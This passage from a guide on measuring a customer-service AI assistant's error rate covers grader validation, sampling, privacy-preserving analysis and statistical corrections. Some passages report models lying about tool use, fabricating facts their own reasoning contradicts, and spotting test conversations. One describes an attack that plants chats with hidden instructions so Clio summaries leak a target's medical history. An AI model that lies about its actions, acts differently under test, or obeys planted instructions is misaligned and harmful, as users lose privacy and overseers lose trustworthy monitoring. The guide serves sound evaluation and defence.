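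Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen faulty answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 in the 2024 experiments, which used ten samples per question and models that are now several generations old. Results were much worse in *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the bank BNY that tested 13 uncertainty methods on seven sets of questions. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62. Across the four models tested, 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations, depending on the question set, got answers that all had the same meaning, so their entropy was zero. The 99% figure was for summaries of financial texts, a task uncomfortably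 close to the insurer's work.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that smaller models also repeat their errors. Over 68% of one class of confident errors persisted across ten repetitions, and consistency checks were barely better than chance at telling confident errors from confident correct answers.

If the developer lets customers see the probabilities that a model gives to each word, those probabilities can reveal some of these errors. In the BNY tests, measures that use them often did better than semantic entropy, but no method was best on every test set. Each set had only 30 to 200 examples, so the rankings are uncertain. Repetition also adds five to ten times the original cost, by Biswas and Vernier's estimate, which is why Datadog chose a grader instead.

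### Reading the model's activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, can contain signs of an error that never appear in the output. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained linear probes to find these signs. Each probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the current word belongs to an invented name, date or citation. To get training examples, the researchers had models write long answers and used Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, to mark which details were real.

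On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87. Small trainable additions to the model raised this to 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The probe works while the model is writing and adds almost no computation. With 10% of real details wrongly flagged, the best version found only about 70% of invented ones, which the researchers consider insufficient for production use. The training labels were also imperfect. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, their labelling method found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details.

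The insurer can't see the activations of a model it rents, but it may be able to pass its assistant's answers through a freely available model and probe that one instead. A probe trained on one model also worked on text written by other models, with AUROC typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower.

But these probes test for false statements about the world, whereas most of the insurer's faulty answers make claims that its documents don't support. *PARALLAX* (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six collections of texts. On one collection, RAGTruth, all 22 scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than chance. Graders that compare the text with the documents do far better on RAGTruth, so for now the insurer should prefer them.

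### How the detectors compare

Scores from different tests are hard to compare. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, point out that test collections differ in where the answers came from, what counts as a hallucination, and whether the unit is a word, a sentence or a whole answer. Comparisons are more useful when several detectors are run on the same material.

Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, did this with seven detectors and 6,461 human-marked texts covering six tasks. The table shows how well five of the detectors picked out the exact faulty words. The F1 score combines the share of faulty words found with the share of flagged words that were faulty, and a perfect score is 1. The RAGTruth detector is a language model trained on part of the RAGTruth collection.

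| Detector | Type | Questions about supplied documents | Biographies | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Trained on human-marked data | 0.865 | 0.354 | 0.518 |
| GPT-5-mini | General model with instructions | 0.603 | 0.525 | 0.498 |
| LettuceDetect | Trained on human-marked data | 0.833 | 0.198 | 0.482 |
| FAVA | Trained on synthetic data | 0.696 | 0.244 | 0.381 |
| PsiloQA | Trained on synthetic data | 0.072 | 0.363 | 0.239 |

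RAGTruth and LettuceDetect score very well on questions about documents, but those questions come from the same collection the detectors were trained on. On other material their results are mediocre or worse. GPT-5-mini had the most consistent scores and was the best at finding faulty sentences, scoring 0.691 against 0.632 for MiniCheck. An insurer that buys a specialised detector because of one high score could find that it performs much worse on the insurer's own material.

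Detectors also tend to score lower on realistic material. Lynx, an open-source detector that Biswas and Vernier used for comparison, had an F1 score of 0.84 on the partly synthetic collection and 0.73 on RAGTruth, where models made the errors without being prompted to. Ren and colleagues used real user conversations from 2023, in which 31.4% of answers were faulty. The best of six freely available models, Qwen-3-32B, found 65% of the faulty answers, and its published scores imply that it passed 83% of the sound ones. The six models had no documents or web search, so graders with either should do better.

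False claims are harder to detect in long answers than in short ones. In tests by Obeso and colleagues on Llama-3.3-70B, the detection score for semantic entropy dropped from 0.81 on trivia questions to 0.71 on long factual answers and 0.60 on long medical ones. The best probe's score fell from 0.98 on trivia questions to about 0.90 on long answers. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

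There is much less evidence for languages other than English. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations. One of the collections in SHAM-Bench has human labels in 14 languages, but Huang and Lane used only its English part. The insurer therefore has no good published figure for how well a grader will perform on its Spanish answers, and has to measure that itself.

### Whether graders share the errors of the models they grade

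When one language model checks another, it will approve a false claim that both have learned. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

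Kim and colleagues then used some models' answers as the answer key for grading others. The graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accepted mistakes they would also have made. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked correct answers wrong. So if the insurer moves to a better model and keeps its old grader, the measured error rate could rise even though the answers have improved.

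Giving a grader the policy should help, because it then doesn't have to rely on what it has learned, but models also misread texts in similar ways. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to decide whether one statement follows from another, which is very close to checking an answer against a document. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, their nine votes contain as much information as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent ones. The best single model did about as well as the majority vote on one set of questions and better on two others. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

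Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the 9% shouldn't be applied to clear questions about a deadline. Some of the apparent errors may also come from debatable human labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two quite different kinds of grader made correlated errors, but could not establish whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

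The evidence on favouritism is more reassuring. Jacovi and colleagues found that models scored their own answers only about 3% higher on average. In another FACTS test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grading alone, ranked models in the same order as a panel of graders from three companies. This agreement is limited evidence, because the panel may share Gemini's errors and the graders had the correct answers to compare with.

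Choosing a grader from another developer is sensible but doesn't solve the problem, because most of the overlap in wrong answers also exists between models from different companies. In the study by Kim and colleagues, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 percentage points in the 71-model data, and by 7 in a larger set, after allowing for accuracy and other features. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each combination of model and grader against verified answers.

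### Validating a grader

The insurer validates a grader by comparing the grader's verdicts with those of human reviewers on answers from the insurer's own traffic. Two reviewers and an adjudicator follow the full procedure without seeing the grader's verdicts. Staff must not use the same answers to improve the grader's instructions, or the comparison will make the grader look more accurate than it is.

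The main difficulty is that faulty answers are rare. A random sample of 500 would contain about 20. If the grader flagged 14 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 85%. A better plan is to run the grader first, then have reviewers mark a random sample of the answers it flagged and another of those it passed. The results for one month might be as follows.

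| Grader's verdict | Answers in the month | Answers reviewed | Faulty among those reviewed | Estimated faulty in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 300 | 90 (30%) | 6,000 |
| Passed | 180,000 | 700 | 7 (1%) | 1,800 |

The grader flagged an estimated 6,000 of 7,800 faulty answers, so its sensitivity is 77%. It passed 178,200 of 192,200 sound answers, so its specificity is 92.7%. Calculating sensitivity directly from the reviewed answers, as 90 out of 97 or 93%, overstates it because the reviewers saw a much larger share of the flagged answers than of the passed ones.

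The sensitivity estimate is uncertain because it depends on only seven errors found among the passed answers. The true error rate among those answers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, which would put the sensitivity anywhere from about 87% down to 62%. Reviewing the 1,000 answers in this example already takes 100 hours, but if the insurer can review more, most of the additional answers should be ones that the grader passed.

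Severe errors may be too rare to test this way. Staff can instead plant some in correct answers, for instance by changing "60 days" to "90 days", and count how many the grader finds. They should report this result separately, since planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

The staff should record the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for English and Spanish, with the number of answers behind each figure. They should also record the date, the rubric, the grader's exact instructions and the versions of both models. They will need the sensitivity and specificity to correct the measured error rate for the grader's mistakes. They should repeat the validation whenever the grader's instructions or either model changes, because the change can alter these figures.

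## Choosing which conversations to review

The insurer's reviewers have time to mark about 1,000 answers a month, which takes 50 hours if one person marks each answer. The best way to choose them from 200,000 depends on whether the insurer wants to estimate how common errors are or find as many as possible. A sample that is good for finding errors usually gives a badly wrong estimate of the error rate.

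### Random and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every answer has the same chance of selection. The insurer's software could assign each answer a random number when storing it, then pick the 1,000 answers with the lowest numbers at the end of the month. Taking the first 1,000 answers of the month wouldn't be random, and it would miss answers about a hailstorm on the 20th.

A random sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 39 faulty ones. The estimated rate would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, meaning that about 95 in 100 such samples would give a rate within 1.2 points of the true 3.9%. The sample is only 0.5% of the traffic, but the margin would be about the same if the assistant gave 20 million answers a month.

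Simple random samples are less precise for small parts of the traffic. Suppose 10% of the insurer's questions are about coverage (whether a policy pays for a particular loss), and 12% of those answers are faulty, compared with 3% of all other answers. The sample would include only about 100 coverage questions, giving a margin of error of 6.4 percentage points, so the staff could hardly tell whether the rate was 6% or 18%.

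In a stratified sample, the staff divide the traffic into groups, called strata, and draw from each separately. If they draw 500 coverage questions and 500 others, the reviewers should find about 60 faulty answers in the first group and 15 in the second. The combined rate of 7.5% is nearly twice the true rate because coverage questions make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the traffic.

To correct this, the staff weight each reviewed answer by the number of answers it represents. Each coverage answer represents 20,000 ÷ 500 = 40 answers, and each of the others represents 180,000 ÷ 500 = 360. The estimate is then 60 × 40 + 15 × 360 = 7,800 faulty answers, or 3.9%.

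| Coverage answers reviewed | Other answers reviewed | Margin for coverage questions | Margin for all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 (simple random sample) | About 900 | 6.4 points | 1.20 points |
| 175 | 825 | 4.8 points | 1.15 points |
| 500 | 500 | 2.8 points | 1.38 points |

The split in the middle row gives the narrowest margin for the overall rate. It barely improves on a simple random sample, so the main reason to stratify is to learn more about coverage questions. With 500 of each, the insurer more than halves the margin for those questions, and the overall margin widens only from about 1.2 to 1.4 points.

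Before anyone can draw this sample, software has to sort all 200,000 questions into the two strata. It will misclassify some, but this doesn't bias the overall rate as long as the weights use the software's own counts.

### Flagged answers

Reviewers find many more errors per hour when they read answers flagged by a filter, a grader or a customer. When the insurer validated its grader, 30% of the flagged answers were faulty, so 1,000 of them would contain about 300 faulty answers instead of 39. Even a weak signal helps. OpenAI used models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and reports on its alignment blog that these were roughly twice as likely to contain model misbehaviour.

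But the insurer's error rate isn't 30%, and the staff can't work out the real one from the flagged answers alone. The number of flags is no better a measure, because a stricter filter flags more answers even if the answers stay the same.

Flagged answers can contribute to a rate if the staff also review a random sample of the unflagged ones and know every answer's probability of selection:

estimated number of faulty answers = sum of 1/π over the faulty answers found

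where π is the probability that the staff would select that answer. In the grader's validation, each faulty answer found among the flagged ones counts as about 67 (20,000 ÷ 300), and each one found among the passed ones as about 257 (180,000 ÷ 700), which again gives 7,800.

Staff can put all the answers that drew complaints in one stratum and sample the rest at random, without knowing how likely a customer is to complain. But weighting can't correct for answers that had no chance of selection.

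A collection of difficult cases can also be a poor guide to whether new models behave better or worse than earlier ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, examined real prompts that OpenAI had kept because earlier models had misbehaved on them. In 13 cases, a type of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common in live use from one model to the next. The difficult prompts predicted the direction of 7 of these changes, about as many as random guessing would. A random sample of ordinary conversations predicted 12, though 13 cases is a small number to judge from.

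NIST's Generative AI Profile suggests active learning along with sub-sampling the traffic. In active learning, reviewers mark the answers that the grader scores with the least confidence, since these are the most useful for improving the grader. The staff use the verdicts to update it, then repeat the cycle. This makes good use of the reviewers' time, but about half of these borderline answers may be faulty whatever the overall rate is, so the staff should leave them out of the monthly estimate.

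### Several answers from one conversation or user

A sample of 1,000 answers contains less information if many of them come from the same conversations, because errors in one conversation are often related. If the sample has m answers from each conversation and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the equivalent number of independent answers is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The same formula reduced nine graders to about two independent votes. Suppose the insurer reviews 200 conversations with five answers each, and the correlation between answers in the same conversation is 0.3. The 1,000 answers then provide about as much information as 455 independent ones, which raises the margin of error from 1.2 to 1.8 points. A spreadsheet that treats all 1,000 answers as independent will understate the margin as 1.2 points.

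The staff can avoid the problem by drawing conversations at random and reviewing one randomly chosen answer from each, but this again requires weights. In a selected conversation with ten answers, each answer has a one-in-ten chance of being reviewed, so the reviewed answer must count ten times as much as one from a single-answer conversation. Without the weights, the insurer would underestimate its error rate if answers in long conversations are wrong more often.

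*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. The conversations came from a table that was itself a sample, taken at a rate that had changed over time, so the researchers adjusted their weights to match the total number of messages sent. Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) sampled the model's outputs at random for some analyses and kept only the latest from each conversation, which favours long conversations. For other analyses, it sampled whole conversations, which gives long and short ones equal weight.

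Heavy users can also dominate a sample. Duke University's health system has an assistant called Scout that searches patient records. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most active fifth of Scout's 2,635 users submitted 59% of the tasks. A random sample of tasks would mostly show how well Scout serves those users.

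Staff who want to know how well an assistant serves a typical user should sample users instead of conversations. For one analysis, Chatterji and colleagues took up to six messages from each user. If the insurer wants to know what share of customers received at least one wrong answer, it should draw customers at random and review everything the assistant told them that month.

### When reviewers find no errors

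If reviewers check 300 random answers and find no faults, the true fault rate could still be about 1%, or 2,000 faulty answers a month for an assistant that gives 200,000. This follows from the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent answers are all sound is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

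Yeh and colleagues mention that a manual review of 187 claims made by Scout found no fabricated content. Even if those claims were a random sample, up to about 1.6% of all Scout's claims could still be fabricated. This upper limit would be higher if many of the 187 claims came from the same answers.

If the insurer's assistant makes 78 severe errors a month, a random sample of 1,000 answers has only about a one-in-three chance of containing any. Under the rule above, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 answers and find no severe errors to show that fewer than one answer in 10,000 has one, which would take 1,500 hours. It makes more sense to look for severe errors among flagged answers and in strata where they would do the most damage, such as questions about deadlines.

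The rule of three also assumes that reviewers notice every fault. Williams and colleagues were more cautious when they searched about 700,000 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed only that they would find any type that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. This gave a detection limit of about 3 in 100,000, several times higher than the rule would give. To look for rarer failures, they suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, as the insurer does with coverage questions.

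### Replayed questions and fixed tests

Before the insurer moves to a new model version, it can send the new version last month's questions and check the answers. Williams and colleagues tested this method at OpenAI. They chose user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next answer. They used the share of these answers with a given fault as their forecast of how often the fault would occur after release.

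The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied in accuracy. For lying about tools, the forecast was 198 cases per 100,000 answers and the live rate was 207, up from 65 for the previous model. For fabricated facts, meaning statements presented as true although the model's own reasoning indicated otherwise, the forecast was 127 and the live rate was 322. The previous model's rate of 268 would have been a closer estimate. Across all 20 categories, replay was no more accurate on average than assuming the previous model's rate would continue, though it usually did better where the rate changed a lot.

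The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay system and the live one, not from changes in what users asked. The insurer should therefore replay questions through the full system customers will use, including its retrieval software, instructions and filters. Any tools should be read-only so that a replayed conversation can't register a duplicate claim. The questions should also be recent, since misbehaviour rates at OpenAI often varied more while one model was in service than between successive models.

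For more frequent checks, the insurer can send the live assistant a fixed set of questions, for example 200 every night, and compare the replies with answers its experts have agreed on. Since the questions stay the same, a drop from 190 correct answers to 170 suggests a change in the assistant rather than in what customers ask. Staff should label these questions in the logs to keep them out of the random sample.

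A fixed set is also a practical way to measure omissions, because the experts only have to list the required facts once. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) presents a method for generating up-to-date tests of assistants that search patient records. The tested models rarely hallucinated but often left out relevant facts, particularly when those facts were scattered across the record.

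The score on a fixed set isn't an estimate of the live error rate, because customers don't ask those 200 questions in those proportions. The score can also rise without the assistant improving in general, if staff fix only the answers that failed. The questions also go out of date. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations.

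Test questions should look like real ones. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were tests, it labelled about 5% of both live and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those in each group of conventional tests. The format, such as exam-style questions, usually revealed the test. The insurer could avoid this by adapting its test questions from customers' messages and keeping the typing errors.

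### Privacy and excluded conversations

Customers of a home insurer may type in their address, the details of a burglary or the reason they can't climb a ladder. They should be told beforehand that staff may read what they type, and in some places the law may require their consent. At Duke, all Scout users accepted an agreement stating that the system would log their use for safety monitoring, quality improvement and product development.

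Software can remove names and addresses before reviewers see a conversation, but it shouldn't remove what they need to judge the answer. If it deletes every date, they can't tell whether a customer is still within the 60 days for reporting storm damage. It could instead shift all the dates in a conversation by the same number of days. It should also attach the terms of the customer's policy before it removes the policy number.

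If the insurer must delete conversation logs after 30 days, for example, the staff have to draw the sample before then. They may need permission to keep the redacted sample longer so they can recheck old verdicts when the rubric changes.

Staff will not be allowed to read some conversations. Suppose that a tenth of the insurer's traffic comes from landlords whose contracts forbid staff to read their conversations, and that 6% of the answers these landlords receive are faulty. The rate in the remaining traffic is then 3.7%. Reviewing more of that traffic will make staff more confident in the 3.7% figure, but it will still be too low for the assistant as a whole.

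If the staff are allowed to count the landlords' questions by topic, they can correct for a difference in what landlords ask about, but not for worse answers to the same kinds of questions. They should therefore report that the 3.7% applies to 90% of the traffic, and calculate how much the other 10% could change the overall rate. If the error rate in answers to landlords is between zero and 12%, the overall rate is between 3.3% and 4.5%. Sending the assistant test questions written from a landlord's point of view would help narrow this range.

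Published studies have the same limitation. Chatterji and colleagues left out business accounts, deleted conversations, and users who were logged out, gave their age as under 18, or had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. Williams and colleagues also excluded conversations with file attachments, and state that their rates best represent the remaining traffic. Excluding attachments would leave a serious gap for an insurer whose customers upload photographs of damaged roofs.

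### Analysis without reading the conversations

Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its Claude models, lets staff see patterns across conversations without reading them. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, and a final check removes any description that contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions.

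The insurer could use such a system to discover that customers have started asking about sewer backups, or that the assistant declines unusually many of those questions. Sewer backups would then be a sensible new stratum. But the system groups conversations by topic without checking any answer against a policy, so it can't replace the reviewers. Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour and can't prove that a problem is absent.

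Chatterji and colleagues used a simpler method, in which one model removed personal information from the messages and others sorted them into fixed categories, so none of the researchers read a message. They checked the sorting by comparing the models' choices with human judgements on conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication. In a separate analysis of users' jobs, an outside partner released results only for groups of at least 100 people.

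Checking public chats may not be enough. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude conversations through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) reports that some of the groups' questions worked well on the public dataset WildChat but produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. An insurer would do better to let a few authorised people check some of its own conversations, with the customers' consent.

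Summaries of groups can also leak personal information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding chats that resembled a target's and contained hidden instructions to reveal the target's details. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic target chats. An outside audit of Anthropic's pilot didn't identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it didn't consider this kind of attack. Anyone can add chats through an insurer's public chat window, so the insurer should keep these summaries as confidential as the conversations.

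### Published sample sizes

The developers' studies give sample sizes and dates rather than the fraction of traffic they reviewed.

| Study | Sample | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues, general use of Claude | 1 million conversations | 8 days in October 2024 |
| Chatterji and colleagues, main sample | About 1.1 million messages | May 2024 to June 2025 |
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | About 700,000 conversations | Two weeks in March 2026 |
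| Anthropic's pilot, each outside group | About 250,000 conversations | April and May 2026 |

ChatGPT users sent about 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a day a year later, so the main sample contained an estimated one to six of every million messages. Models did the sorting and grading in all these studies, so the sample sizes don't show how many answers people should review.

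There is no agreement on how often to monitor either, and Rao and colleagues list this among the field's open questions. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's live rates from one to three weeks after its release. The insurer could draw about 33 answers a day instead of 1,000 at the end of the month. The monthly margin of error would be about the same, but reviewers might notice a serious fault within days. The insurer should also run the fixed questions straight after every change to the documents, instructions, filters or model.

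## Estimating the error rate and detecting a change

If an automated grader flags 6% of the insurer's answers, the true error rate is probably not 6%, because the grader misses some faulty answers and flags some sound ones, and these mistakes rarely cancel out. Staff who know the grader's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true rate from the flagged share.

### Correcting the flagged share

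Suppose the staff have improved the grader's instructions since they first validated it, and its sensitivity is now 80% and its specificity 97%. The flagged answers are a mixture of faulty ones that the grader caught and sound ones that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

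If the grader flags 6% of answers, the true error rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.77 = 3.9%. In a month, the grader flags about 6,240 of the 7,800 faulty answers and about 5,770 of the 192,200 sound ones, so nearly half of its flags are wrong.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

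When errors are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. A grader with a specificity of 94% would flag 6% of answers even if every answer were sound, so the same 6% could occur with no errors at all. If it flagged only 5%, the formula would give a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to estimate how often items in two reviews of a scientific paper were similar, sets negative estimates to zero. At the insurer, a zero would mean only that all the flags could be false alarms, not that the answers were sound.

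A grader that flags nothing is even less informative, because the formula then gives an error rate of zero or less whatever the grader's accuracy. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which the grader flagged nothing but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The conversations were with AI agents that carry out transactions.

The same paper warns against mixing units. Its sensitivity figure of about 20% was the share of defect patterns that the grader found, but the formula requires the share of faulty conversation turns that the grader found. The insurer would make this mistake if it used a grader's sensitivity to faulty claims to correct the share of flagged answers.

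### How precise the corrected rate is

The staff know the grader's sensitivity and specificity only from a calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the grader have marked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine this uncertainty with that of the graded sample:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/s + r² × Se(1 − Se)/d] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

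Here f is the flagged rate among n graded answers, r is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and the calibration set contains d faulty and s sound answers.

With 2,000 graded answers and a calibration set of 200 faulty and 400 sound ones, the corrected rate is 3.9%, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. Uncertainty about specificity contributes 70% of the variance, the graded sample 29% and sensitivity 1%. The grader wrongly flagged 12 of the 400 sound answers, which could easily happen if its true specificity were 95% or 98%. The corrected rate would be 1.3% in the first case and 5.1% in the second. The small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend moves the interval to about 1.1% to 6.3%.

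Grading more answers would hardly narrow the interval, which would still run from 1.8% to 6.0% if the insurer graded all 200,000. Marking more sound answers is more useful. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the marking between faulty and sound answers, which in this case would change the split from 200 faulty and 400 sound to about 85 and 515.

The formula also assumes that answers are independent. If many answers come from the same conversations, staff can use a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on thousands of random resamples and takes the middle 95% of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled whole papers, because pairs from one paper were related, and also varied the sensitivity and specificity in each resample. The insurer would resample whole conversations.

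The grader may not be worth using here. If people marked a simple random sample of 600 answers, the margin of error would be 1.5 points, compared with the 2.5 points the insurer gets by using 600 marked answers for calibration. Finding 200 faulty answers by random review would mean reading about 5,100 answers, which would be enough to measure the error rate to within about half a point without any grader.

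Lee and colleagues work out when the grader helps, assuming that people mark a fixed number of answers and the grader marks an unlimited number. With an error rate of 3.9% and a sensitivity of 80%, the grader's specificity would have to exceed about 98% for it to help. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human marking alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. So at the insurer the correction makes sense mainly when a calibration set can be used for many months.

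### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Reviewers mark a random sample of the month's answers, and staff use it to measure how far the grader overstates or understates the error rate:

estimated rate = flagged rate in the other answers − (flagged rate in the reviewed sample − faulty rate in the reviewed sample)

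Suppose the reviewers find 44 faulty answers in a random 1,000, and the grader flags 66 of the same 1,000. The grader overstates the rate by 2.2 points. It flags 6.0% of the other answers, so the PPI estimate is 6.0 − 2.2 = 3.8%. The human verdicts alone would have given 4.4%. The PPI estimate is lower because the grader flagged more of the reviewed sample (6.6%) than of the other answers (6.0%), so the sample probably contained more faulty answers than usual.

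Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that this estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the grader is, provided that the reviewed answers are a random sample. An inaccurate grader makes it less precise, though, and can make it worse than using the human verdicts alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a weight, λ, that controls how much the grader counts:

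estimated rate = faulty rate in the reviewed sample + λ × (flagged rate in the other answers − flagged rate in the reviewed sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves the grader out of the estimate. The best value for the insurer is about 0.5, which gives 4.4 + 0.5 × (6.0 − 6.6) = 4.1%.

The table compares the methods when people mark 1,000 answers and the grader marks all 200,000. It assumes an error rate of 3.9% and uses the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues for the three methods that need them.

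| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.5 points |
| Human verdicts on a random sample | 1.2 points |
| PPI | 1.2 points |
| PPI++ | 0.9 points |
| Human verdicts on 300 flagged and 700 passed answers, weighted | 0.7 points |

PPI++ is as precise as human review of about 1,650 random answers, so the grader saves the insurer more than 30 hours of reading. The design in the last row is more precise still because reviewers see more of the flagged answers, where most of the errors are. The insurer already used this design to validate the grader, so it can also estimate the error rate from the same 1,000 answers. The design's margin of error is only approximate because reviewers would find perhaps six errors among the 700 passed answers.

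Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is more precise than the correction whenever the grader is imperfect and the samples are large. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to another model. With human labels for a tenth of the votes, 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for the correction. An interval 96 points wide gives almost no information about a percentage. But the graders in that test were barely better than chance on some comparisons, and the error rates in the paper's simulations ran from 10% to 90%. The gap between the methods should therefore be smaller at the insurer, as it is in the table.

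### When old labels mislead

PPI loses its advantage if the staff reuse last month's human verdicts. Suppose the error rate doubles to 7.8% while the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so the grader now flags 9.0% of answers. The correction recovers the true rate of 7.8%. PPI subtracts last month's overstatement of 2.1 points and gives 6.9%, which is too low because the grader overstates the rate less when more answers are faulty. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and prefer the correction for this reason.

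But the correction is safe only if the grader is as accurate on the new answers as on the old ones. Suppose an updated model writes correct answers in a style that the grader more often mistakes for errors. If specificity falls from 97% to 95%, the flagged share rises to 7.9%, and the correction with the old specificity gives an error rate of 6.4%, although the true rate is still 3.9%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how serious this can be when people compare two models using one calibration set. The paper measures a grader's quality by J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The correction divides by J, so it multiplies any mismatch in the calibration by 1/J, which is only 1.3 for the insurer's grader but 5 for one with a J of 0.2.

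Fiedler had two graders mark biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One grader, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. In his case study, using the same calibration for both models could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. In his simulations, the correction was worse than the uncorrected shares of flagged answers once the grader's quality differed enough between the models.

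He recommends estimating J for each model and comparing the estimates before sharing a calibration set between models. This is another reason to repeat the validation after every model update. The insurer needs fresh labels every month anyway to notice such changes, so PPI++ or the weighted sample is the better choice for the monthly figure. The correction is more useful for quick estimates between reviews.

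Whichever method the insurer uses, it should publish the flagged share alongside the estimated rate and its interval, and give the number and dates of the human-marked answers. Readers can then see how much of the result comes from the grader.

### Noticing that the rate has changed

Even if nothing changes, the measured rate will differ from week to week by chance. A control chart shows how much variation to expect. If the baseline rate is p and reviewers mark n random answers a week, the usual upper limit is

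p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a baseline of 4% and 500 answers a week, the upper limit is 4% + 3 × 0.88% = 6.6%. The reviewers would expect about 20 faulty answers a week and raise an alarm at 34. A false alarm would occur about once in nine years. The lower limit is 1.4%, and a result below it also deserves attention because the reviewers may have become careless.

Because the chart gives so few false alarms, it is slow to detect a real change. If the true rate rose to 6%, the chart would have only about a one-in-four chance of showing it in any one week. At 8%, the chance would be about 86%. Marking 500 answers takes 25 hours a week, more than double the insurer's present budget.

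Staff who want to compare two periods can calculate beforehand how many answers they need. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size, the number per period is approximately

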